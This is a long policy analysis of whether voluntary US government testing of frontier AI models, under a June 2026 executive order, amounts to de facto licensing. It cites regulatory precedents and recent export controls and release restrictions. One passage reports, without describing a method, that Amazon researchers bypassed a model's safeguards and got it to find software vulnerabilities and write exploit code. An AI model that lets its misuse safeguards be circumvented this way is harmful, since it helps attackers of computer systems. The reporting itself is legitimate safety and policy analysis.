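In 2018 Congress made some filings compulsory. The requirement covers certain investments in companies that work on critical technologies, and deals in which a foreign government gains a substantial interest in a company that deals with critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. The government tried out compulsory filing in a pilot programme, then adopted its main provisions as permanent regulations in February 2020, as the Congressional Research Service's *Deadlines, Programs, and Regulations Mandated by FIRRMA* describes. (FIRRMA is the 2018 law.)

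Most of the system is still voluntary. In 2025, CFIUS assessed 140 short declarations, 51 of which the parties said were mandatory. It also reviewed 207 full notices, and some of those may have been mandatory too, since a company can meet the requirement with either kind of filing. The committee also looks for deals that nobody has reported, and that year it opened 62 formal inquiries into such deals and asked for a filing in nine cases.

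A president first blocked a foreign purchase under this system in 1990, but Congress did not make any filing compulsory until 2018. Even while filing was voluntary, the government could block a purchase that the companies had not reported. CAISI's tests could gain the same kind of force only if some other part of the government could act against a model that its developer had declined to submit.

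Export controls could make a voluntary test a requirement in practice. The Commerce Department can require a licence before a company supplies a technology to foreign persons or countries, a power the administration used against Anthropic in June 2026. A developer that sells worldwide could lose its foreign customers until officials granted the licence, and might have trouble giving its own foreign employees access to the model. If officials seemed more likely to impose controls on models they had not examined, a cautious company would submit its models even if no rule required it.

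But a threat works better when cooperation removes it. CFIUS offers the parties to a deal a legal assurance, which lapses only in special circumstances such as a material misstatement. Neither CAISI's agreements nor the June 2026 order gives an AI developer anything comparable. A company could submit its model, wait for the tests to finish and still face export controls, so submitting a model is less attractive than filing with CFIUS.

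### What buyers, courts and insurers expect

The closest precedent for voluntary model testing is probably the FDA's consultation on genetically modified crops. The agency reviews a new product before it goes on sale and raises any concerns with the developer, but has no formal power to approve or reject it. Unlike CAISI, the FDA does not run tests itself and relies on the developer's data.

The arrangement dates from 1992. According to *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops*, FDA then considered foods from these plants substantially equivalent to foods already on the market, with no need for special regulation unless their characteristics raised safety questions. Under the process described in FDA's *Programs on Food from New Plant Varieties*, a developer may first meet officials to discuss what evidence would be relevant. It then completes its own safety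 assessment and submits a summary, and FDA considers questions such as whether the food contains a new toxin or allergen. Once all issues are resolved, FDA tells the developer by letter that it has no questions about the assessment and that the developer is still legally responsible for the food's safety.

The FDA completed its first consultation in 1994. In 2001, it reported that every food of this kind on the American market had gone through the process before sale. It now says that developers "routinely participate".

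Developers consult the FDA partly for commercial reasons. *Regulatory approaches for genome edited agricultural plants in select countries and jurisdictions* notes that buyers, shippers and traders may insist on a consultation before they will handle a crop. Consultation also has a legal benefit. Cochran, in *Premarket Notice Concerning Bioengineered Foods*, describes the completed consultation as a credential stating that the developer has met the "prevailing standard of care". The FDA does not approve whole foods before sale, but it can act against unsafe ones, so developers have reason to answer its questions in advance.

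In *Administrative Guidance and Genetically Modified Food*, Rubin and Sax conclude that companies feel compelled to take part in a review that the FDA calls voluntary. This is the process Poynton described, and it happened without a law. Rubin and Sax object to it because an agency that relies on guidance can avoid the public comment that a formal rule requires. They argue that open rulemaking would give smaller companies more say and help them compete with the dominant agricultural companies. Londoño made a similar complaint about AI.

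A voluntary process can also be awkward to use, because no rule sets out what it involves. *The Purple Tomato Story* describes how the developers of a genetically modified tomato began talking to the FDA in 2014 and finished their application in March 2020. The agency had no application form, so they made a freedom of information request for a copy of someone else's successful application. They suspected that the lack of a form left officials freer to ask whatever they liked. Much of the six years presumably went into developing and studying the tomato, so the dates do not measure the delay caused by the consultation.

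The FDA tried to turn the custom into law. FDA's *Premarket Notice Concerning Bioengineered Foods* (2001) proposed requiring companies to submit safety information before selling these foods, with at least 120 days' notice according to Cochran. The agency said its public meetings had shown considerable support for a mandatory and more open process. Some in the food industry agreed. A representative of grocery manufacturers told GAO that assessments should be mandatory, and a rice industry representative thought an earlier review of one unauthorised variety would have reduced the economic damage when it escaped into the food supply.

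By July 2008 the FDA still had not completed the rule. Its officials told GAO that the rule might no longer be necessary, because the voluntary process worked well and fully protected public health. *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops* later found that the agency had taken no further action, and the consultation is still voluntary.

So the custom became nearly universal, and its success gave officials a reason not to make it law. Poynton's argument fits how developers and their customers behaved, while Loesel's argument that voluntary testing removes the need for coercion fits how the agency behaved. The case also shows the limits of Loesel's off-ramp, because a developer whose buyers insist on an FDA letter cannot easily do without one, even if the law doesn't require it.

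The same pressure could reach AI companies through lawsuits. When somebody sues for negligence, a court asks what a reasonably careful company would have done. If nearly every leading developer submits its models to CAISI, a claimant can cite that practice as evidence that a company that skipped the tests was careless. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned clients after the June 2026 order that voluntary frameworks with broad participation tend to "harden into de facto standards of care".

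A legislature can strengthen this incentive by rewarding participation. According to ASPR, the federal health department's preparedness office, an Ohio law has since 2018 given companies a legal safe harbour if their security programme reasonably conforms to the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, and Connecticut followed in 2021. Liu reports that Iowa and Utah have similar laws. A company that ignores the framework breaks no law, but may lack this defence if someone sues it over a data breach. Ohio also accepts several other frameworks, so companies have some choice in how they qualify. An AI law that accepted only CAISI's tests would give developers much less choice.

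Insurance could make refusing a test expensive before anything had gone wrong. An insurer that covers a developer against lawsuits needs some way to judge how dangerous the developer's models are. It might charge more for a model that no government tester had examined, or decline to cover it. This is more speculative than the effect of contracts or liability, because the insurer would have to believe that the tests predict claims, and a very large developer might choose to bear the risk itself.

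### Emergency powers and the 2023 reporting rule

The quickest change from voluntary to compulsory happened in AI, between the White House commitments of July 2023 and the reporting rule in President Biden's order that October.

Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which allowed him to act without a new vote in Congress. The Executive Office of the President's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to impose the requirement on companies that were developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showed an intention to. The term meant a large general-purpose model that could pose a serious danger to security or public health, for example by helping people without expert knowledge make biological weapons.

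These companies had to tell the government about their training plans and how they protected the model's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous abilities and weaknesses, and what they had done in response. Until NIST had written guidance on such tests, companies had to report any testing they had done on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events and whether a model could copy itself.

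The rule covered any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, until the Commerce Department chose its own threshold. Anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power. A separate provision relied on an emergency statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. It directed the Commerce Department to propose requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used for cyberattacks.

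This rule went one step beyond voluntary access but was still two steps short of a licence. In the same order, Biden told agencies to incorporate NIST's voluntary AI risk framework into safety guidelines for critical infrastructure. Within 240 days of the guidelines' completion, officials were to take steps to make suitable parts of them mandatory. He also asked the Department of Homeland Security for recommendations on regulating models that could contribute to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, including requirements for safety evaluations. Thierer's warning that autumn about voluntary guidelines turning into regulation therefore had a basis in the order, although the guidelines were for infrastructure owners and operators, not AI developers as such.

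The reporting rule lost its legal basis in January 2025, when Trump revoked Biden's order after less than 15 months, according to Ropes & Gray. Neither imposing the reporting duty nor removing it required a vote in Congress.

The October rule came after the July promises, but that doesn't show that the promises led to it. They may have made the rule easier to impose, since companies that had agreed to test their models would have results to report. But Biden's legal authority came from a statute passed in 1950, and he could have used it even if no company had promised anything. The episode also leaves open whether the same statute would allow a president to demand the models themselves or forbid their release.

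### How large a threat would be enough?

The risk that a government will punish a refusal can be enough to make companies take part. A calculation with invented numbers shows how large that risk would have to be.

Suppose a company has a model ready to launch, and agreeing to a government review would delay the launch by 30 days. The company can refuse and launch today, but officials may later ban the model for 90 days. If refusing raises the probability of a ban by *p*, the company loses an average of 90 × *p* days of sales by refusing, compared with 30 days by taking part. It therefore does better to take part when *p* is greater than one third.

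If the review delays the launch by only 5 days, the threshold falls to 5 ÷ 90, or about 6 per cent. In general, the threshold is the length of the delay divided by the length of the ban. The table shows a few other cases.

| Delay caused by the review | Threshold if a ban lasts 90 days | Threshold if a ban lasts one year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 6% | 1% |
| 30 days | 33% | 8% |
| 90 days | 100% | 25% |

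The bottom row matches the 90 days of government access in the draft of the June 2026 order. If a review takes as long as the ban, a company gains nothing by agreeing to it, even when a ban is otherwise certain. Shortening the review to 30 days makes it far less of a burden, but also means a much smaller threat is enough to get a company to agree. On these assumptions, the change that Sacks called a "game changer" for companies would also have made it easier for officials to apply informal pressure. The actual delay might be even shorter if the company could finish its own tests during the government's review.

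The calculation assumes that the company cares only about days on sale, values each day equally and is indifferent to risk. It also assumes that the length of a ban is known in advance and that the review has no other drawbacks or benefits. The first weeks after a launch may be worth more than later ones, particularly if a rival is about to release a similar model, and this would make a company less willing to wait. Fear of losing government contracts or frightening investors would make it more willing to wait. A review might also find a flaw that the company would be glad to fix.

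The most important assumption concerns *p*, the difference between the risk of a ban if a company refuses testing and the risk if it takes part. Suppose the risk is 50 per cent if it refuses and 10 per cent if it takes part. The difference is 40 percentage points, so with a 30-day review the company should take part. If the risk after refusing were only 40 per cent, the difference would be 30 points and it should refuse. If cooperation gives no protection, the difference is zero and the company has no reason to volunteer, however frightening the government is. The difference could be negative if testers might find something that prompts a ban that would not otherwise have happened.

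Companies have to guess *p* from what officials say and how officials have treated other developers. One well-publicised punishment of a company that refused could raise every developer's estimate above the threshold, without any change in the law or explicit threat. The effect of punishing a company that had cooperated would be much harder to predict.

### How often do voluntary programmes harden?

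These five precedents cannot show how often voluntary tests become requirements, because they are too few and are not a random sample. People who write about regulation tend to choose programmes with an interesting outcome, so schemes that stay voluntary and cause no trouble get less attention.

How many of these five cases hardened depends on the definition. In three of them, the cybersecurity framework, foreign investment review and the 2023 AI commitments, the law came to require something of somebody. Under a stricter definition, in which a voluntary review must lead to a new general power to refuse permission, none of the five hardened, since the president could already block foreign purchases when filing was optional. The food consultation meets neither definition, but it may have constrained developers more than the short-lived AI reporting rule did.

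The speed varied just as much. Compulsory AI reporting came after about three months, and the cybersecurity framework became binding on agencies after three years. The food consultation has remained legally voluntary for more than thirty years.

The cases help show when a voluntary measure can become a requirement. Officials imposed one fairly easily where they already controlled the people who had to comply, as with federal agencies, or already had a statute to rely on, as Biden did. They had neither for the privacy principles, which never became requirements. With AI, the government has contracts to award and export controls to impose, so a president who wanted to pressure developers would have some means of doing so.

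Finding out whether voluntary testing itself makes licensing more likely would require comparing how often licensing followed for technologies that had a voluntary programme and for similar ones that did not. Examples of voluntary programmes that became mandatory cannot show this, however many there are.

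## What did the US order of June 2026 say, and why was its first signing cancelled?

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, twelve days after calling off the signing of an almost identical draft. Both texts provided for a voluntary review of new models and contained the same sentence disclaiming any licence requirement.

### From Mythos to a drug-style approval

Anthropic's Mythos alarmed officials because it could attack computer networks. UK AISI found that the model could carry out, with some reliability, a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a person about 20 hours. In April Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, met the heads of the largest banks to discuss the danger, according to Semafor's *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries*. Anthropic had kept Mythos from the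 public, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched its capabilities by early May, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

On May 4, the *New York Times* reported a plan for an executive order that would create a working group of technology executives and officials, according to Reuters' *White house considers vetting AI Models before they are released, NYT reports*. Two days later, Kevin Hassett compared the review of AI models with FDA drug approval and said it was "really quite likely" that the testing would extend to every AI company, according to Claims Journal's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). He didn't say clearly whether companies would have to take part, but listeners could reasonably take the comparison as a proposal for licensing.

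The White House backed away from it within a day. That night Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, wrote on X that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers". On May 7 a senior official said that Hassett's words had been "taken out of context a little bit" and that the White House wanted "partnership" with companies, according to *White House distances itself from tighter AI regulation* (2026).

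Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser now at the Foundation for American Innovation, and Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas had already proposed a milder plan on May 5, in which the government could "kick the tires" of a new model during a short voluntary period. The Defense Production Act, which Biden had used for his reporting rule, lets a president prioritise defence contracts, subsidise the production of critical goods and collect information from companies, for instance by inspecting their books. Ball and Frazier thought that none of these powers covered an order to hand over a model. They also expected courts to reject the use of two other statutes, one on economic emergencies and one on communications.

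Under their plan, a developer whose model had materially new capabilities would give it to CAISI two or three weeks before general release. If CAISI found that the model endangered important computer systems, it would tell CISA, whose director could decide that a serious incident was imminent and draw on an existing federal fund to help governments and businesses protect their networks. The plan would not let officials postpone the release.

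Ball and Frazier thought companies would agree because they hoped to avoid a mandatory system and because none would want a headline about a lab that had bypassed federal testing before a wave of cyberattacks. Even this very limited scheme depended on companies volunteering because refusing looked bad, which is close to the pressure Poynton warned about.

### Bessent and the Bannon letter

Within the administration, Bessent pressed for faster action. Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues (2026), in *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy*, reported that he clashed with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whom he thought too slow in protecting infrastructure and the financial system. But Bessent does not seem to have wanted licensing. Officials who spoke to TechCentral.ie placed him and Wiles in a middle camp that favoured a voluntary framework. They described Defence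 Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy, Emil Michael, as wanting tighter restrictions on models like Mythos, largely because they feared China would get hold of them.

The open demand for licensing came from Trump's supporters outside government. In mid-May Steve Bannon, an adviser in Trump's first term, and more than 60 allies signed a letter organised by Humans First, a conservative group. They endorsed "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of potentially dangerous frontier systems before deployment, and cited the strict controls on nuclear materials and aircraft, according to the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models*. Bannon repeated the demand in an interview for Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026). Axios also reported that even officials who supported testing had backed away from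 the idea of government approval.

Republican voters may have been closer to Bannon than to those officials. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports a poll by the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, in which 79 per cent of Republican voters wanted the government to test models before release and 87 per cent wanted it to be able to block models that pose a national security threat. The second figure probably overstates support for a general licensing system, because the institute campaigns for regulation and few people would want a company to release a model that a pollster has described as a threat.

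### The cancelled signing of May 21

The draft that officials had ready by the third week of May was much closer to Ball and Frazier's plan than to Bannon's. The main difference was that it allowed the government up to 90 days of access, while Ball and Frazier had suggested two or three weeks. Companies had lobbied for 14 days.

On Wednesday, May 20, the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony the following afternoon. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the executives were already in the air.

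David Sacks had left his post as Trump's AI adviser in March but still had influence with the president. Officials had briefed him on the draft and believed he would support it. On Wednesday night he began to raise objections. These included the concern that the voluntary system could become mandatory in practice and that future administrations could abuse it, according to a *Washington Post* report relayed in The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*. On Thursday morning he called Trump without warning White House staff. He told the president that companies were already cooperating, and that federal review would slow innovation and hurt the country in its race with China, according to Cai, Haslett and Wendler (2026), in *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns*.

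These accounts rest on anonymous sources, including a White House official who complained that Sacks had "derailed" the order. Sacks did not respond to Politico's request for comment, but the accounts are consistent with what he had said in public. On his podcast that month, he said pre-release approval was "solving a problem that didn't really exist", because AI companies were already keeping such models from the public. Pigman (2026) reported in *Who killed Trump's AI order?* that he accused "AI ideologues or doomers" of using Mythos to build permanent new infrastructure in Washington.

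The fear of licensing was one of several objections to the order, and there is no public evidence that it was the one that persuaded Trump. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger the American lead over China, but he did not mention licensing. A source quoted in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) said that Trump "just hates regulation". Some people in the industry also questioned why the Treasury should have a leading role in finding and fixing software flaws. Politico's sources said the signing was delayed partly because some chief executives could not attend at short notice. The *Washington Post* reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had also lobbied Trump, but Musk and Meta said those conversations took place after he had decided.

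The industry was also divided. OpenAI and Anthropic had indicated support for the voluntary system. Frazier and Rozenshtein accepted that 90 days was a real disadvantage in a fast race and that a voluntary programme could become a template for a mandatory one. But they argued that cancelling the order left the government to obtain access informally, on terms it set case by case. According to press reports that Kahn cited, the White House was already stopping Anthropic from giving Mythos to more companies. Someone worried about informal licensing therefore had reason to want written rules, even if those in this draft were limited.

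### What changed before June 2

Wiles, Bessent and Cairncross revived the order. Executives at several of the largest AI companies helped by telling the administration that it could not put off a framework forever while models grew more powerful. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that Trump approved the new version after a meeting on the evening of June 1, which Sacks joined by phone. Trump signed it privately the next day.

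The signed order kept most of the draft's text. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a note from a lobbying firm, found two notable differences. The signed order cut the maximum period of government access from 90 days to 30, and it added the secretary of commerce to the officials to consult, where the draft had named only the director of NIST. Sean Cooksey of BGR, formerly Vice President Vance's counsel, concluded that Sacks had won the battle over the delay but "lost the war when practically the same document was signed anyway".

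The leaked draft in Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* already contained the disclaimer about licensing, word for word, although Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) treats it as a June addition. A source told Axios that Sacks and Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, had pushed for such language. If so, they had obtained it before the first signing. Sacks still warned officials in May that the voluntary system could become mandatory, then in June cited the disclaimer to answer people with the same worry. The only changes to the order in between were a shorter window and a different consultee, and neither makes a future mandate less likely.

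The two published texts also don't settle a disagreement in the Senate. FedScoop's *Treasury's Bessent backs Trump's AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026) reported that on June 3 Senator Mark Warner told Bessent he had seen a draft that was "stronger than strictly voluntary" about industry's part in cybersecurity, and Bessent replied that only a deadline had changed. The draft Gizmodo published was voluntary throughout, so Warner may have been describing an earlier one.

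### Section 3, clause by clause

Much of the order concerns the government's own defences against cyberattack. In Section 3, which covers the review of models, Trump gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA 60 days to set up a benchmark and a voluntary framework. They had to consult the Commerce Department through NIST, but the text in the Federal Register does not mention CAISI, which already had testing agreements with the leading developers.

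Section 3(a) requires the agencies to develop a classified benchmarking process for assessing "the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models" and to set the threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. A model that excelled at designing pathogens but was poor at hacking would fall outside the definition. The order itself gives no number or test for the threshold. It leaves officials to share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".

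The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting other officials. On a strict reading, the director chooses the threshold. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), a law firm's commentary, reads the order as giving the director the final say over which models meet the threshold. Either way, an intelligence agency has the decisive role. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) warns that developers may not know beforehand whether a model qualifies, and that the public would not be able to comment on the criteria, although it usually can when federal agencies set standards.

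A commentary in Just Security favored mandatory review and treated the benchmark as a foundation for it. It argued that cyber capability is unusually easy to test, because a model either exploits a vulnerability or fails to. This partly answers the objection that officials cannot measure the danger of a general-purpose model. Officials would still have to decide how much hacking ability is too much, which requires a judgment about risk as well as a measurement.

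Section 3(b) lists what developers "would be able to" do under the voluntary framework, starting with asking the government whether a model still under development is a covered frontier model. There is no stated penalty for a developer that never asks. Arnold & Porter pointed out that this omission could leave agencies room to create incentives for taking part.

Second, the developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The order calls for protection of the company's secrets and intellectual property during that time. The 30 days are counted back from the planned release to trusted partners, which may come before the public release, though news reports often described the period as 30 days before public release. If a developer planned to give a model to selected banks and utilities on September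 1, government access could begin on August 2. If the banks and utilities then had the model for six weeks before the public did, the public would get it in mid-October. The order does not limit the length of that second stage. A developer might have chosen such a stage anyway, as Anthropic did with Mythos, so the government would not necessarily have caused a delay of the whole ten weeks.

The text also doesn't specify what happens if the testers have not finished after 30 days, or if they and the developer disagree about how to fix a flaw. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) concluded that the developer could apparently go ahead, though it might fear legal and financial retaliation.

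Third, the developer can "collaborate" with the government to select the trusted partners. The stated aims are secure innovation and better protection of critical infrastructure. The order doesn't list criteria for choosing partners or provide a way to resolve disagreements over the choice. Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the same provision in the draft could let the government pick winners and losers, which Wiles had said the administration would not do.

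### What the disclaimer in 3(c) covers

Section 3(c) is a rule for interpreting the rest of Section 3. Under it, nothing in the section "shall be construed to authorize" any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing new AI models. If the NSA announced that nobody could release a covered model without its consent, it could not cite Section 3 as its authority.

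The clause is narrower than a ban on licensing because it applies only to "this section", denying authority that Section 3 might otherwise seem to give. An agency that can require a licence under another law still can, since Section 5(a)(i) preserves "the authority granted by law to an executive department or agency". That includes the Commerce Department's power over exports, which the department used against Anthropic's models ten days after the signing. A president can generally direct how departments use their discretion, so Trump could also have told agencies not to use their existing powers to hold up a model's release, but he did not do so in this order.

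The list in 3(c) also leaves out the steps between voluntary access and a licence. It names licensing, preclearance and permitting, which all involve permission. A rule that a developer must submit its model for testing, but may release it whatever the result, is arguably none of these. Section 3 would not authorise that rule, because 3(b) provides only for a voluntary framework, but an official who found the power in another statute could impose compulsory testing without contradicting the disclaimer. The disclaimer is also limited to "mandatory" requirements, and an official who merely hints that a company would be wise to wait has not created one on paper.

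A company that thought officials had broken the promise in 3(c) could not sue under the order, because Section 5(c) provides that the order creates no right enforceable in court against the government. If an official told a developer to wait for the NSA's results or lose its federal contracts, the developer would need to show in court that the official had violated the Constitution, a statute or a contract. Such claims can succeed. According to the Brennan Center, a federal judge found that the Defense Department had acted unconstitutionally when it declared Anthropic a supply chain risk.

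Provisions like 5(a)(i) and 5(c) weaken 3(c), but they are standard in executive orders and both were in the May draft, so there is no reason to think that anyone inserted them for that purpose. The parts of Section 3 that protect companies are as unenforceable as 3(c). If testers kept a model for 40 days or leaked its details, the developer could not rely on the order's 30-day limit or its confidentiality terms in court. It would need to have secured those terms in a separate agreement before handing over the model.

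## Did US testing work as a licence in practice in 2026?

In the weeks after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, both Anthropic and OpenAI had to restrict their newest models, Anthropic because of a legal order and OpenAI because of a request. Both widened access only after talks with officials. For about a month, a developer with one of the most capable models could not count on selling it freely without the government's agreement. The evidence that this continued later in the year is weaker.

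### The export controls on Fable and Mythos

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, a week after the signing. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. No law required an official to approve the launch. The US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

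The company received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's note, classes it as an "is-informed letter", which tells a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. US rules can treat sharing a technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Americans could still legally use both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

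The government didn't publish the letter, but Reuters obtained a copy. Anthropic complained that the letter lacked specific details of the security concern. Lutnick pointed to the risk that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models (Kim, 2026, *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*). A report by researchers at Amazon, which sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service, set off the order. The researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

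The administration and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the workaround was. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, the administration blamed Anthropic's "recklessness", and the workaround opened up the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic denied this in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), saying it had given the same tasks to older and weaker models, including some from OpenAI and the Chinese company Moonshot. Many of them found the same vulnerabilities, and all of them could reproduce the one exploit demonstration.

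Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but its claim is specific enough that anyone with the Amazon report could check it. If the claim is right, officials acted on a finding that would have counted equally against models already on sale. Anthropic said applying the same standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

Lutnick lifted the controls in two stages. On June 26, his second letter exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On June 30, he withdrew the controls on both models. His announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, cited his department's evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models. The public regained access to Fable on July 1, 19 days after losing it.

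In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens for dangerous requests. It blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

Anthropic also promised the government expanded early access to future models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside the evaluators, and computing power for official research. It presented some of this as a continuation of existing work and didn't describe any of it as a condition of getting Fable back. But the company had just lost its main product for nearly three weeks, so it was in a poor position to refuse.

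The legal basis was doubtful. Lutnick relied on a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and on a regulation about exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries. Mayer Brown considered the use of both unprecedented. The Commerce Department had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a customer use software over the internet is not an export. A bill in Congress would give the department power over such remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the department lacked that power. The military intelligence regulation concerns countries such as China and Russia, so it was an odd basis for a directive that covered Canadians. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn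 the directive.

The Commerce Department had imposed a literal licence requirement, but only for foreign users and three days after the launch, so the episode was closer to a product recall than to a regulator rejecting an application. The return of the models looks more like licensing, because Anthropic had to satisfy officials before it could offer the models worldwide again, and nobody had told it in advance what would be enough.

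### GPT-5.6 and the "green light"

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is a better example of officials influencing a release before it happened. While Fable was still offline, the White House's cyber and science offices asked OpenAI to give the model only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. Altman had spoken to Lutnick the day before the report, and a source said Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of government had "tested and approved" the model. The source explained that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities and that "this is what's happening with models of that caliber".

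OpenAI agreed, and began a limited preview on June 26. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* said the company was doing this at the government's request and had "shared" the partners' participation with officials, which could mean only that it had sent them a list. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved the participation of around 20 companies. According to a report in The Information, relayed in McNeal's *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (2026), Altman told staff in a memo that officials would be "approving access customer by customer". The memo is probably a better guide than the public post, because Altman was telling employees what to expect, whereas the post had to avoid offending the government.

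Officials restricted GPT-5.6 even though OpenAI rated it below "Critical", the company's most serious category of cyber capability and the point at which it requires stronger safeguards. In tests on two web browsers, the model found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not build a complete working attack on its own. But OpenAI acknowledged that such tests can't capture every way people might use a model, and gave this as a reason for releasing in phases.

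OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from the people who defend computer systems, among others. It accepted the restriction as "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks", which is how an applicant thinks about a permit. But OpenAI had started showing the model to officials before Anthropic's shutdown, so fear of the same treatment can't explain all of its cooperation.

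CAISI carried out more tests during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On June 26, Axios reported OpenAI's account that officials supported a wider launch unless the extra testing raised concerns. On July 7, a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light", and OpenAI announced a public launch for July 9. Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) also quoted a White House official's denial: "No such permission is required or granted." The official said that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies" and that any testing was voluntary.

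OpenAI doesn't seem to have seen it that way. Smillie (2026) reports in *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S* that the company said it had received a green light from the government's leadership. Altman told CNBC that OpenAI had made "many changes" during a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Bessent, but he didn't say what the changes were. He thought government testing was good "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick", and expected the next release to go more smoothly.

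The White House official was right that no law required OpenAI to wait, but the company waited 13 days between the preview and the public launch, and it could reasonably have judged the delay worthwhile. On June 26, Fable had been offline for two weeks, with no known return date. If OpenAI expected its own wait to last two weeks and feared a 90-day ban, it was better off agreeing if refusing would have raised the probability of a ban by more than 14 ÷ 90, or about 16 percentage points. If it had known that a ban would last only 19 days, as Anthropic's did, the threshold would have been about 74 points. Not knowing how long a ban might last was probably a strong reason to cooperate.

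### The unpublished framework

Both companies had complained about the lack of settled rules. The White House completed a framework by August 3 that could have supplied such rules, but CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that an official gave no details of its contents. White House staff went over the framework with selected companies the next day, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported, citing three sources, that the administration did not plan to release it.

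Even the companies involved had trouble consulting the rules. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, and industry sent back proposed edits. A month later, Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported that officials had not let anyone scan or photograph the final version when they presented it, so the companies were essentially relying on memory. National security doesn't fully explain this restriction. The order classified the benchmark, but Constantin notes that the framework is not classified, and a government can publish the procedure for a test without publishing the test.

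Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended the meetings. They told Axios (*Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026) that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either. This sounds broader than the order, which based coverage on cyber capabilities alone. A model good at designing pathogens might now be covered, though the sources didn't say so.

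The framework leaves out open models, which include many of the strongest Chinese systems. An American developer may also be able to avoid review by releasing a model openly, though few companies would want to give away their most valuable product for this reason. The exclusion is awkward for a policy about dangerous capabilities, since nobody can recall an open model after release.

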